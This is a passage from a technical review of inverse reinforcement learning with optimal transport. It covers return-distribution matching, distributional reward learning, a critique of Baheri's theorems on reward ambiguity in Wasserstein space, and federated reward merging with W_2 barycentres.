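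*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles* (Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets, 2020) describes this weakness in general. Any rearrangement of the states that leaves the reference distribution unchanged also leaves ν_R unchanged, and a continuous state space usually has an infinite-dimensional family of such rearrangements. Unequal weights rule out some of these rearrangements. With weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance between (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0) rises to 0.6. But (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) still have the same distribution, because 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

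Using returns instead of single rewards deals with most of the shaping problem. Along any path, the discounted shaping terms cancel in pairs:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

If every path begins in the same state s₀, shaping with a potential Φ shifts the distribution of returns by −Φ(s₀) without changing its shape. Adding a constant c to the reward shifts the distribution by c/(1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues proved that knowing the return of every possible path from the start determines the reward up to shaping with Φ(s₀) = 0 and changes to the rewards on transitions the agent can never reach. The distribution of returns contains much less information, because it doesn't record which path earned which return.

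The distribution of returns contains information that the occupancy measure lacks. Suppose two agents each choose twice between rewards of 0 and 1, without discounting. One tosses a fair coin once and makes the same choice both times, so its return is 0 or 2. The other tosses the coin before each choice, so its return is 1 with probability 1/2. Both agents have the same occupancy measure, but the W_1 distance between their return distributions is 1/2.

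Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, use this distance to train agents that copy an expert's attitude to risk. They mostly assume the expert's reward is known, so they compare policies under one reward instead of comparing rewards. If the W_1 distance between two return distributions is at most ε, the expected returns differ by at most ε, and the averages over the worst fraction α of outcomes differ by at most ε/α.

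There is also a practical reason to choose W_1 over total variation, which compares probabilities value by value. With total variation, the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the learner knows the environment and the reward.

### Optimality profiles

Haug's group used the distribution of returns as evidence about the reward. Their learner receives demonstrations of mixed quality and a histogram of the reward collected from each moment onward. They call this histogram an optimality profile and imagine an expert providing it as a summary judgement. The learner then searches for a reward whose distribution of returns on the same demonstrations is close to the profile in Wasserstein distance, typically W_2.

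The distributions include future rewards because immediate rewards may reveal little about an agent's skill. In a large gridworld with +10 at a goal, −10 at a trap and roughly 0 elsewhere, an excellent agent and a terrible one both receive roughly 0 at nearly every step. Their histograms of immediate rewards therefore look almost the same, while their histograms of returns differ more as the discount factor approaches 1.

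Because many rewards can match the same profile, the learner also gets a little direct supervision from pairs of trajectories ranked by quality and sometimes from a few trajectories with known returns. The full objective is a weighted sum of the transport distance, a penalty for ranking pairs in the wrong order, and a penalty for errors in predicting the known returns.

The group tested the method on LunarLander, a simulated game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. They typically used 10 to 50 ordered pairs and fewer than 10 known returns. The reward model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 16 units. To judge a learned reward, they trained a new agent on it and scored that agent with the game's true reward.

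The results depended heavily on the demonstrations. One set came from 100 policies of low to medium quality, and the agent trained on the resulting reward learned to hover over the landing area without landing. After the researchers added three trajectories from a near-optimal policy, the new agent landed, switched off its engines and slightly outperformed the best demonstration. With other sets, agents sometimes dropped to the ground without using their engines or flew off the screen.

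Without the transport term, the learned rewards correlated less well with the true reward unless the learner received more pairs and known returns. Small amounts of noise in the profile made the results only slightly worse. Profiles with higher discount factors, up to 0.9, gave better fits, which Haug and colleagues attribute to these profiles constraining the reward more strongly.

But they calculated every profile from the true reward and left to future work the question of whether people can provide useful histograms. The hovering agent's learned reward also fit the demonstrations well but was unreliable in the parts of the game that only good pilots reach.

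### Rewards that are themselves random

So far each state-action pair has had one fixed reward. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that the reward varies from one occasion to the next, and they learn a distribution q(r | s, a) for each pair. This reward is already a distribution, so it needs no conversion.

Matching average returns can't reveal how spread out the rewards are. Matching whole return distributions in Wasserstein distance does use the spread, but Wu and colleagues object that it leaves out a basic assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, which is that the expert should do at least as well as the learner under the recovered reward. They use first-order stochastic dominance to express this. One return distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding that threshold.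 With F_E and F_π as the cumulative distributions of the expert's and the learner's returns, the violation of dominance is

∫ max(0, F_E(z) − F_π(z)) dz

W_1 is the integral of |F_E(z) − F_π(z)|, and the violation is the part of that integral where F_E(z) is greater than F_π(z), meaning the learner is more likely than the expert to get a return above z. If the expert always gets 2 and the learner always gets 1, W_1 is 1 and the violation is 0. If they swap returns, W_1 and the violation are both 1. The method adjusts the reward distributions to make the violation small, with a penalty for departing from a prior, while training the policy to do well under a chosen measure of risk. In most experiments that measure is the average of the worst 5% of returns.

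The simplest test is a 5 × 5 gridworld with two goals, one of which gives a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. A risk-averse expert chose the more reliable goal in 9 of 10 demonstrations. The method recovered both goals and the high variance at the unreliable one. A Bayesian method that matches only average returns recovered the mean rewards reasonably well but not the variance.

That result relies on knowing that the expert dislikes risk. An expert who is indifferent to risk but values the unreliable goal less would make similar choices, and ten trajectories aren't enough to distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues say that their method recovers a reward distribution compatible with its assumptions, but not necessarily the true one. They also found that the choice of risk measure matters little as long as it isn't too far from the expert's.

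They then applied the method to recordings of mice exploring an arena without explicit rewards. They divided the behaviour into ten recurring movements, such as grooming and sniffing, and compared the inferred rewards with measurements of dopamine, a chemical that carries reward-related signals in the brain. The average inferred reward correlated modestly with the average dopamine level, at around 0.3, although the method inferred the rewards without using the dopamine data. The inferred distributions were also closer in W_1 to the dopamine distributions than those from the Bayesian method.

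The method also did well in a simulated robot running task with rare, heavy penalties for going too fast. It learned from 10 demonstrations and reached an average return of 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for an agent that copied the expert's actions directly. In a related test, Wu's team kept the random rewards but replaced the dominance objective with one that matched average returns. Performance fell from 1.00 to 0.22 on a scale where the worst variant scored about 0.

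A method can learn a distribution of returns without learning a distribution of rewards. Karimi and Ebadzadeh's *RIZE* (2025) models the full return distribution only to get a more robust training signal, and it still chooses its policy by the expected return.

### The behaviour a reward leads to

We can also represent a reward function R by the behavior of an agent that optimizes it, rather than by converting its values directly. One way is to map R to ρ_π*, the occupancy measure of its optimal policy π*. When several actions are optimal, we need a rule to pick a single π*, such as choosing among those actions with equal probability.

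Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number and shaping don't change the optimal policy, so they don't change this distribution. In the three-action example, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) both put all their mass on the third action, so the distance between them is zero. The opposite reward, (12, 11, 10), puts all its mass on the first action, so its distance from the other two is 2, the largest possible.

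This map is of little use for measuring ambiguity, though. If an expert always takes the first action, every reward that makes that the only best action maps to the same occupancy measure, so the distance between (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) is zero. The average distance between such rewards would be zero no matter how ambiguous the expert's behaviour was.

The map is also discontinuous. The rewards (1, 0.999, 0) and (0.999, 1, 0) are a distance of 1 apart, although an agent that followed the wrong one would lose only 0.1% of the range of possible returns.

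The maximum-entropy model smooths out these jumps. It gives each reward R a noisy policy π_R, and running this policy produces a distribution over paths:

p_R(τ) = p₀(s₀) Πₜ π_R(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where τ is the path s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The policy depends only on Q(s, a) − V(s), and shaping lowers both terms by Φ(s), so it cancels. Skalse and colleagues proved that p_R leaves open only shaping, redistribution over next states and rewards on transitions the agent can never reach, none of which affects the ranking of policies.

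With one state, p_R gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/λ). When λ is 1, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12) both give probabilities of about (0.09, 0.24, 0.67). The next table compares four of the maps on three pairs of rewards.

| | (0, 1, 2) and (10, 11, 12): same ranking | (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10): opposite rankings | (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9): same best action only |
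|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as mass, σ = 0 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Reward values, equal weights | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal behaviour | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy behaviour, λ = 1 | 0 | 1.15 | 0.24 |

Only the maximum-entropy map gives zero for the equivalent pair and a positive distance for both other pairs. But it is sensitive to scale. Doubling (0, 1, 2) to (0, 2, 4) doesn't change the ranking of policies, yet the distance between the two rewards is 0.28, because an agent with larger rewards makes fewer mistakes. The distance also depends on λ. When λ is 100, every reward in the table leads to nearly random behaviour, and the distance between the opposite rewards falls from 1.15 to about 0.013.

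Whether shaping changes the distribution over paths also depends on the exact formula for that distribution. Millard and Baheri use a common version in which a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its discounted return up to a final step T. Shaping adds a term γ^{T+1}Φ(s_{T+1}) to this return. The term depends on where the path ends, so shaping can change the distribution unless Φ is zero at the end.

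Both behavioural maps depend on the environment, which can be useful. In the original corridor, they put reward A and its shaped version at distance zero. If the shaping is stored by state and action, the distance becomes positive once someone locks the door to cell 3.

### Distributions over rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior p(R), which says how plausible each reward is before the learner sees any behaviour. The data D then turn it into a posterior:

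p(R | D) ∝ p(D | R) p(R)

The posterior is a distribution over whole reward functions and describes what a learner believes. Wu and colleagues instead model randomness in the reward itself. More data can make the learner more certain about an action's average reward, but it will not reduce any real variation in the reward from one occasion to the next.

To compare two posteriors by transport, we need a ground metric between reward functions, which is what we set out to find. If each learner is certain of a single reward, the only transport plan moves all the mass from one reward to the other, so W_1 equals the ground metric between them. A poor ground metric therefore gives a poor distance between posteriors.

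For example, suppose two learners have the same prior, except that one adds 10 to every entry of every reward. Expert behaviour contains no information about this constant, so their posteriors differ by the same shift however much data they see. If the ground metric is the largest difference in any entry, W_1 between the posteriors is exactly 10, even though the learners agree completely about how policies rank.

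Two learners can also agree on a reward and both be wrong. Suppose an expert chooses between a reward of 1 now and an unknown reward v one step later, and picks each option half the time. Under the maximum-entropy model, the two options must be equally good, so 1 = γv, where γ is the discount factor. If the expert's discount factor is 1/2, v is 2. Two learners who both assume a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that v is about 1.11. As they see more choices, their posteriors become narrower and the distance between them goes to zero, but both estimates remain about 0.89 too low. Skalse and Abate found that even a mild mistake about the discount factor or the transition rule can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

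Two learners can agree and still be uncertain. Two learners with the same prior and the same data have identical posteriors, even if each posterior puts half its probability on (1, 0.9, 0) and half on (1, 0, 0.9). The distance between the posteriors is then zero, but the average distance between rewards drawn from either one is positive. This average measures how uncertain a learner is, given its assumptions.

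To measure error we have to compare a posterior with the true reward R*. There is again only one transport plan, because all the mass has to go to a single point, and

W_1(posterior, R*) = average of d(R, R*) over rewards R drawn from the posterior

where d is the ground metric. Researchers can calculate this in a simulation where they wrote the reward themselves, but not for a human expert whose reward is unknown.

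## Do the theorems about reward ambiguity in Wasserstein space hold?

Baheri measures reward ambiguity by the average distance between the explaining rewards, once the map Φ has turned each of them into a probability distribution. For N candidate rewards, this average is

Δ = (2 / (N(N − 1))) Σ W_p(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs and W_p(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) is short for the distance between Φ(Rᵢ) and Φ(Rⱼ). The central reward is the candidate with the smallest total distance to the others.

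For example, suppose an expert in a one-state problem always takes action 1, and the candidate rewards are (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9). If we treat each reward as mass on three actions at positions 0, 1 and 2, the W_1 distances from (1, 0.9, 0) to the other two candidates are both 0.47, and those two are 0.95 apart. So Δ is 0.63, and (1, 0.9, 0) is the central reward. But it is central only because action 2 is in the middle of the line. If actions 2 and 3 swap places, (1, 0, 0.9) becomes central, and if all three actions are equally far apart, the candidates tie.

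Baheri states four theorems about this construction. The theorem that a central reward exists holds with minor corrections, and the theorem about noise is true but has almost no content. The other claims fail in simple cases or need assumptions that remove the ambiguity.

### Do inferred rewards converge to the true one?

In Theorem 1, a learner infers a reward Rₙ from n expert trajectories. Under "certain regularity conditions", which Baheri does not list, W_p(Rₙ, R_true) goes to zero as n grows.

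This conflicts with reward ambiguity. An optimal expert behaves the same way under R and 2R, so the learner receives the same data and infers the same Rₙ whichever of them is true. If the theorem held in both cases, the triangle inequality would give

W_p(R, 2R) ≤ W_p(R, Rₙ) + W_p(Rₙ, 2R) → 0

so R and 2R would have to be at distance zero. The same argument applies to any two rewards that produce the same data. The theorem can therefore hold for all of them only if Φ maps them all to the same distribution, and then Δ is zero. Knowing λ for a maximum-entropy expert would distinguish R from 2R, but adding 5 to every entry would still leave the data unchanged.

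Baheri first assumes that rewards are bounded, so that they lie in a compact set, where every sequence has a convergent subsequence. Baheri then argues that, with more data, the expected reward of the learner's policy under Rₙ approaches the expert's expected reward under R_true, and concludes from this that the subsequence must converge to R_true.

That last step does not follow, because an expected reward is a single number. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0.9, 0) and the learner outputs (1, 0, 0.9) for every n. Both the expert and the learner take action 1 and earn 1, so their expected rewards are equal from the start. The learner's outputs are bounded and converge, but to the wrong reward. If the learner alternated between the two rewards, its outputs would have convergent subsequences but would not converge.

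A weaker theorem is true. If λ is known and Φ(R) is the maximum-entropy distribution over paths, then a learner that estimates the expert's policy more and more accurately also gets closer to Φ(R_true). But this only means that the learner can predict the expert's behaviour in the original environment, since all the rewards that explain that behaviour are at distance zero from one another.

Another option is to prove convergence to a reward chosen by convention. Lazzati and Metelli take a bounded part of the set of explaining rewards and derive a formula for its centroid, which is its ordinary average. For an expert who always takes the same action in each state, the rescaled centroid gives 1 to the expert's action and 0 to the others in every state the expert visits. A learner recovers this reward exactly with probability at least 1 − δ if it has at least

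log(m/δ) / p

trajectories, where m is the number of states the expert visits and p is the smallest probability of seeing any one of them in a trajectory. In the corridor, every trajectory of three or more steps includes all three cells, so one is enough.

An agent that maximises the centroid reward can still do badly under the true reward. Suppose we swap the effects of "left" and "right" in the corridor. The agent starts in cell 1, chooses "right", and pushes against the wall forever, collecting a centroid reward of 1 at every step. If the true reward is A, which is given only in cell 3, the agent gets nothing. Lazzati and Metelli saw a similar tendency in a 10 × 10 gridworld with reversed arrows, where their method largely repeated the expert's actions.

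### Is there a single central reward?

In Theorem 2, the central reward can be any reward in a compact space, not just one of the N candidates. Baheri claims that a reward with the smallest total distance to the candidates exists, and that it is unique if the ground metric "induces strict convexity".

Existence follows because a continuous function on a compact set has a minimum. The space of all rewards is not compact, because rewards can be arbitrarily large, so we have to limit their size first. The argument also needs Φ to be continuous, so it does not cover the map from a reward to its optimal behaviour, which can be discontinuous.

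Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023) prove a more general result for W_1 in *Wasserstein medians*. Under mild conditions on the ground space, any finite list of distributions has a Wasserstein median, which is a distribution that minimises the weighted sum of W_1 distances to those in the list. However, a Wasserstein median need not equal Φ(R) for any reward R.

The minimizer is not unique when there are only two candidates. The total distance from any point to R₁ and R₂ is at least the distance between them, and every point on a shortest path between them achieves this minimum. For example, if the candidates are at (0, 0) and (1, 0) in the Euclidean plane, the point (t, 0) has total distance t + (1 − t) = 1 for every t between 0 and 1. The Euclidean norm is strictly convex in the usual sense, so the theorem's condition doesn't guarantee uniqueness.

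The proof assumes that the distance to a candidate is strictly convex along any line segment, meaning that it is always lower inside the segment than the corresponding weighted average of its values at the ends. This fails on a segment leading straight towards the candidate, where the distance falls at a constant rate and is therefore linear. In the plane, we can repair the argument by requiring that the candidates do not all lie on one line. Any line then misses at least one candidate, and the distance to that candidate is strictly convex along the line.

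Another problem is that distributions can have many W_1 medians. Carlier and colleagues show that when two distributions have equal weight, every mixture of them is a W_1 median. If one distribution has all its mass in cell 1 of the corridor and the other has all of its mass in cell 3, every distribution over the three cells is a median, because the distances from any cell to the two ends add up to 2.

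With W_2, the distance along a mixture may not be convex. If all the mass starts in cell 1, moving a quarter of it to cell 2 gives a W_2 distance of √(1/4) = 1/2 from the starting distribution. Moving all of it gives a distance of 1, so convexity would allow at most 1/4 for the quarter move. Carlier's group restrict themselves to W_1 because larger values of p lead to "delicate non-convex problems". Xu and Yao (2026), in *Relative Wasserstein Spatial Depth for Cluster Number Selection in Distributional Data*, use medians based on W_2 to cluster distributions. They have to assume that each median is unique and describe the general question as open.

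Squaring the distances fixes the problem in Euclidean space, because the ordinary average of any number of candidates is then the unique minimiser. With candidates at 0 and 1, for example, the total t² + (1 − t)² is smallest only at t = 1/2. Zhu and colleagues point out that Baheri's formula leaves the distances unsquared, so it defines a median rather than a barycentre.

Squaring the distances doesn't always make the best choice unique for distributions on a finite set. Suppose one distribution has all its mass in cell 1 and another has all its mass in cell 2, one unit away. A mixture with a share q in cell 2 has squared W_2 distances of q and 1 − q from them, which add up to 1 for every q. Putting all the mass halfway between the cells would give 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and would be the unique best choice, but a finite set of state-action pairs may have no halfway point.

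If a central reward is meant to give a policy with low average regret, the ordinary average is the right choice. The best possible return under each candidate reward doesn't depend on which policy we choose, and a policy's return is linear in the reward. So, as Lazzati and Metelli show, the policy with the highest return under the average reward also has the lowest average regret.

Following the median reward can be worse than following the average reward. Suppose two of three equally weighted candidate rewards are (1, 0.1, 0) and the third is (1, 0, 0.9), and that Φ maps the two different rewards to different distributions. The median is (1, 0.1, 0), because a candidate with more than half the weight is always the unique median. If action 1 becomes unavailable, an agent that follows the median takes action 2 and loses 0.9 under the third candidate and nothing under the other two, for an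 average loss of 0.3. The average reward is about (1, 0.07, 0.3), so an agent that follows it takes action 3 and has an average loss of about 0.07.

The median is less sensitive to errors than the ordinary average. Carlier and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, someone would have to corrupt at least about half of the distributions to move the W_1 median arbitrarily far. A single faulty candidate with enormous entries can move the average anywhere.

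### Do noisy demonstrations change the inferred reward only slightly?

Theorem 3 compares the reward inferred from a policy π with the reward inferred from a noisy version, π′ = π + εη, where η says how the noise changes each action's probability. Baheri claims that for every ε > 0 there is a constant C(ε) such that

W_p(R*(π), R*(π′)) ≤ C(ε)

where R*(π) is the reward inferred from π. The proof writes the change in the reward as g(ε, s, a), assumes that |g(ε, s, a)| is at most some function h(ε), and sets C(ε) = h(ε). This assumes the bound it is supposed to prove.

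The theorem is also weak as stated, because C(ε) doesn't have to be small when ε is small. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, no two of them can differ by more than a fixed amount. With C(ε) set to that amount, the bound holds for any algorithm, even one that ignores the demonstrations and picks a reward at random.

Robustness requires C(ε) to go to zero as the noise disappears, but this can fail under the optimal model of behaviour. Suppose the expert always takes action 1 and the learner infers (1, 0, 0). If noise then makes the expert take action 2 once in a million steps, a learner that still assumes the expert is optimal must conclude that actions 1 and 2 are equally good. Every reward with r₁ = r₂ differs from (1, 0, 0) by at least 1/2 in some entry, however rare the noise is.

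A useful version of the theorem holds for a maximum-entropy expert. Lazzati and Metelli show that the rescaled centroid is log π_E(a | s) in this case if the expert can reach every state. Suppose both the original and the noisy policy give every action a probability of at least p, and no probability changes by more than ε. The slope of the logarithm is at most 1/p in this range, so no entry of the centroid changes by more than ε/p. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.1.

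The entries for rare actions are much more sensitive to changes in probability. Raising an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 changes its entry by log 10, or about 2.3. For the same reason, in Lazzati and Metelli's analysis, the number of trajectories that guarantees an error of at most e in every entry grows in proportion to 1/(e²p). Their algorithm replaces very low observed frequencies with a minimum value, because an action missing from the data would otherwise receive a reward of minus infinity.

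### Where does the transport go?

In the proofs of Theorems 3 and 4, Baheri replaces the Wasserstein distance with

W_p(R₁, R₂) = ( ∫ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a)|ᵖ ds da )^(1/p)

This is the ordinary L^p distance between two functions. It compares the rewards at each state-action pair separately, with no transport plan and no ground metric between pairs. For example, the L¹ distance between any two of the rewards (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is 2. If we instead treat the rewards as mass on a line, W_1 is 1 when the rewarded actions are neighbours and 2 when they are at opposite ends.

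We can make the formula correct in one way, by representing each reward function as a point mass at itself in a space of reward functions whose ground metric is the L^p distance. W_p then equals the ground metric, as it does for two learners who are each certain of one reward. But transport then adds nothing to the L^p distance, and the problems with comparing rewards entry by entry return.

Other representations give only an inequality. If Φ(R) records how often each reward value occurs under a reference distribution, W_p is at most the L^p distance weighted by that distribution. This upper bound is enough for Theorem 3, but it can't establish Theorem 4's claim that distances grow.

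### Does ambiguity grow with dimension?

According to Theorem 4, Δ increases with d, the number of state-action pairs. Baheri argues that a higher-dimensional space is "more diverse", so the variance of the rewards that explain the expert's behavior should increase, and that Wasserstein distances typically grow with variance.

We can test this in a problem with one state. The expert always takes action 1, which has a reward of 1. The rewards of the other actions are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so every resulting reward function explains the expert's behavior. The table shows the expected distance between two such reward functions under three measures. For W_1, we treat the rewards as mass on actions spaced evenly along a line of length 1.

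| Number of other actions | Sum of differences | Average difference per other action | W_1 between rewards as mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 0.33 | about 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 0.33 | about 0.003 |

The sum grows because it has more terms, while the average stays the same. W_1 falls because high and low rewards balance out over short stretches of the line, so little mass has to move far. If we instead keep neighbouring actions one unit apart, the line gets longer as we add actions, and W_1 rises about tenfold between the two rows.

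The integral in Baheri's proof has a similar problem. The proof treats the state-action space as a region of d-dimensional space, so d is now the number of coordinates. If the region is a cube of side L and p is 1, the integral equals Lᵈ times the average difference. With ten coordinates, Lᵈ is 1,024 when L is 2 and 1/1,024 when L is 1/2. Whether the distance grows or shrinks with dimension can therefore depend on the unit of length.

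For a maximum-entropy expert with known λ, the rewards R(s, a) that explain the behaviour differ only by potential shaping. A distance that ignores shaping therefore gives Δ = 0 for any number of state-action pairs, so adding dimensions doesn't by itself create ambiguity about how policies rank in that environment.

When the expert is optimal, the rewards that explain its behavior form an unbounded cone, and it isn't clear what the average distance between them means. Baheri's formula averages over a finite list, but the cone contains infinitely many rewards. Doubling every reward on a list gives another valid list with twice the average L^p distance, so the average has no definite value until we choose a distribution over the cone.

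That choice can bias the result. Lazzati and Metelli point out that weighting the whole set equally makes the integral diverge. A common alternative is to weight equally all rewards with entries between −1 and 1. But they prove that this favours certain policies in some environments, because the rewards that make one policy optimal fill more of the cube than those that make another optimal.

They solve this by limiting the value of each state and the amount an agent loses by taking a different action once, instead of limiting the entries. With suitable limits, every deterministic policy gets the same share of the space, but the shares can become unequal if the environment changes.

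### What remains of the proposal?

It is still worth asking, as Baheri does, how varied the rewards that explain an expert are and which of them should represent the rest. Once we choose Φ, a ground metric and a way of sampling candidates, we can calculate Δ and check whether it predicts anything useful, such as how much return an agent loses in a new environment. Baheri also describes tests on real inverse reinforcement learning problems as essential.

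In their October 2026 survey, Zhu and colleagues list the proposal as having no reported implementation. They treat it as a way to describe the space of rewards and distinguish it from methods that use transport to match an expert's behaviour. They repeat the claim about dimension without disputing it.

Baheri also discusses rewards with several peaks. A single representation may blur the peaks together, so Baheri suggests using several points or clusters, which takes more computation. Baheri doesn't specify how an agent should choose between peaks.

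A single distribution can have several peaks, so one point in Wasserstein space can represent an ambiguous reward. Replacing conflicting candidate rewards with one central reward loses information. For example, the average of (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) is (1, 0.45, 0.45), which gives actions 2 and 3 the same reward even though each candidate gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0. Keeping two clusters would preserve this difference.

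Xu and Yao now offer a better way to choose the number of clusters. They compare how central each distribution is within its own cluster with how central it would be in the best alternative cluster. In a simulation with two clusters close together and a third far away, two standard criteria merged the neighbouring clusters, while the new criterion found all three. They also applied the criterion to images of handwritten digits and measurements of cells, but not to rewards.

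## Can rewards inferred from several experts be averaged by transport?

Suppose several household robots each learn a reward from a local expert, but privacy rules stop them from sharing their recordings. Federated learning addresses such problems by having devices, called clients, train on their own data and send only the results to a central server. Millard and Baheri merge the clients' rewards with a W_2 barycentre. This barycentre is a practical construction related to Baheri's central reward, but it uses squared distances.

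The clients have the same states and actions but different transition rules, because their homes have different obstacles or their motors have different strengths. Millard and Baheri assume that one true reward, r*, lies behind all the experts. Their method has four steps:

1. Each client fits a maximum-entropy reward to its own demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of numbers describing the state-action pair and θ is a list of weights. The client sends θ to the server.
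2. The server calculates each client's reward on a shared grid of state-action pairs, adds a constant σ and divides by the total. This turns client i's reward into a distribution pᵢ.
3. The server computes the weighted W_2 barycentre p̄ of the pᵢ.
4. It converts p̄ back into a reward and chooses the θ that fits this reward best by least squares.

The server does this only once, whereas most federated methods alternate between local training and merging.

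An exact barycentre would take too long to compute, so the server uses entropic regularisation. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains that a generalised Sinkhorn iteration can solve the regularised problem with one transport plan per client, each linking that client's distribution to the unknown barycentre. The entropy penalty biases the result by blurring it. In *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters*, Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort (2020) trace this bias to the reference measure in the penalty and show how to remove the bias.

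Millard and Baheri compare their method with parameter averaging, which averages the clients' weights θ. Because the rewards are linear in θ, this is the same as averaging the rewards entry by entry.

An earlier paper, *Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning Using Wasserstein Barycenters* (Pereira and Amini, 2025), uses a similar shift-and-normalise step to merge neural networks that balance poles of different lengths. It flattens a matrix of network weights into a list and treats the list as a distribution on a line. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so the distance between two weights in that list means little. Rewards are better suited to transport because some states are closer together than others.

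### Results in simulated tasks

The first test was a gridworld in which clients had different obstacles and chances of slipping, up to 10%. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Grid | Clients | Own environments: local reward | Own environments: parameter averaging | Own environments: barycentre | New environments: parameter averaging | New environments: barycentre |
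|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 20 | 73.7 ± 14.0 | 73.5 ± 14.5 | 76.4 ± 13.4 | 75.3 ± 23.0 | 81.4 ± 19.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 80.9 ± 13.9 | 81.6 ± 14.2 | 89.1 ± 10.7 | 76.1 ± 8.0 | 80.3 ± 9.9 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 84.2 ± 12.6 | 85.1 ± 11.9 | 90.5 ± 9.8 | 78.4 ± 7.3 | 82.6 ± 8.1 |

The barycentre has the highest average everywhere, but the spreads are wide. In new 20 × 20 environments, its lead is 6.1 points and the standard deviations are about 20. Comparing the methods environment by environment would be more informative. Millard and Baheri report the largest gains on the 20 × 20 grid. This is true for new environments, but in the clients' own environments the lead over parameter averaging was smallest on that grid.

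The reward in this test has only two features, the distance to the goal and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Scaling the reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, so the methods differ only in the relative weight they give the two features. Some clients with limited data had learned rewards that favoured approaching obstacles, but the merged reward correctly favoured keeping away from them.

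It isn't clear that the gains come from transport. The barycentre method also normalises the rewards, which changes how much weight each client has, and then refits them to the features. Millard and Baheri don't include an ordinary average of the normalised rewards, which would have separated these effects. Zhu and colleagues write that the approach can improve reward recovery when clients differ, but the experiments measure success rates and returns, not how close the merged reward is to the true one.

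In a second test, Millard and Baheri studied weak clients, whose training they cut short by a random factor. They used ten clients, a 5 × 5 grid and three random seeds.

| Share of weak clients | Own environments: parameter averaging | Own environments: barycentre | New environments: parameter averaging | New environments: barycentre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.97 ± 3.10 | 81.97 ± 1.97 | 86.43 ± 1.86 | 88.27 ± 2.21 |
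| 25% | 84.43 ± 3.35 | 86.20 ± 3.15 | 84.83 ± 2.76 | 85.50 ± 3.02 |
| 50% | 80.17 ± 7.94 | 85.27 ± 2.76 | 82.13 ± 0.91 | 85.67 ± 2.73 |

The barycentre did better when half the clients were weak, but three seeds are too few to be sure of the advantage. If the runs are independent, its lead was 5.1 points in the clients' own environments, with a standard error of about 4.9, and 3.5 points in new environments, with a standard error of about 1.7. Both methods did better in the clients' own environments with 25% weak clients than with none, so differences of a few points are probably due to chance.

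Millard and Baheri then tried four standard control tasks, with six clients and ten seeds per task. They trained new agents on the merged rewards and plotted the true return during training. On CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Pendulum (swinging up and balancing a single link), the barycentre gave higher returns than parameter averaging.

On LunarLander and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, they had to use coarse grids because memory use grows with the square of the number of grid points. They report that the method did noticeably worse than parameter averaging on these grids. LunarLander's grid had five values for each coordinate of position and velocity, but only one each for the angle, the rotation speed and the leg contacts. A reward on this grid can't distinguish an upright lander from a tumbling one.

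### What the theorems prove

Millard and Baheri state in their abstract that they prove the barycentre gives a "more faithful" reward than parameter averaging. Their first theorem doesn't establish this. It assumes that the entries of client i's reward differ from those of r* by at most εᵢ in total. Write E for the weighted average of these errors. The theorem then bounds the error of the merged reward r̄:

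‖r̄ − r*‖₂ ≤ (2√2 · D · Z* / (δ · √Z_min)) · √E

‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. D is the largest distance on the grid, and δ is the smallest distance between different points. Z* is the sum of the true reward's entries after adding σ, and Z_min is the smallest such sum among the true and local rewards.

For parameter averaging, the triangle inequality gives a simpler result:

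‖average reward − r*‖₂ ≤ E

When errors are small, √E is much larger than E. Suppose D/δ is 4, all the sums are 1 and E is 0.01. The bound for the barycentre is then 1.13, while the bound for parameter averaging is 0.01. Two probability distributions can differ by at most √2, or about 1.41, in this norm, so the barycentre bound gives very little information.

The square root can be avoided because different grid points are at least δ apart, so W_2² is at least δ² times the mass moved between them. Using this inequality in the last step of the proof gives a bound proportional to E, but with a factor of 4√2 · (D/δ)² · Z*/Z_min. That factor is at least about 5.7, whereas the factor for parameter averaging is 1.

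Upper bounds don't show which method does better in a particular case, but the barycentre can do much worse than the ordinary average. For example, one state has actions at positions 0 to 10, and the true reward is 1 for action 0 and 0 for the rest. Nine of ten equally weighted clients learn this reward exactly, and the tenth assigns the reward of 1 to action 10 instead. The barycentre of point masses on a line is a point mass at their average position, so it puts the whole reward on action 1, and an agent that follows it gets no reward. The ordinary average gives 0.9 to action 0 and 0.1 to action 10, so the agent still chooses correctly. The barycentre's error is √2, ten times that of the average.

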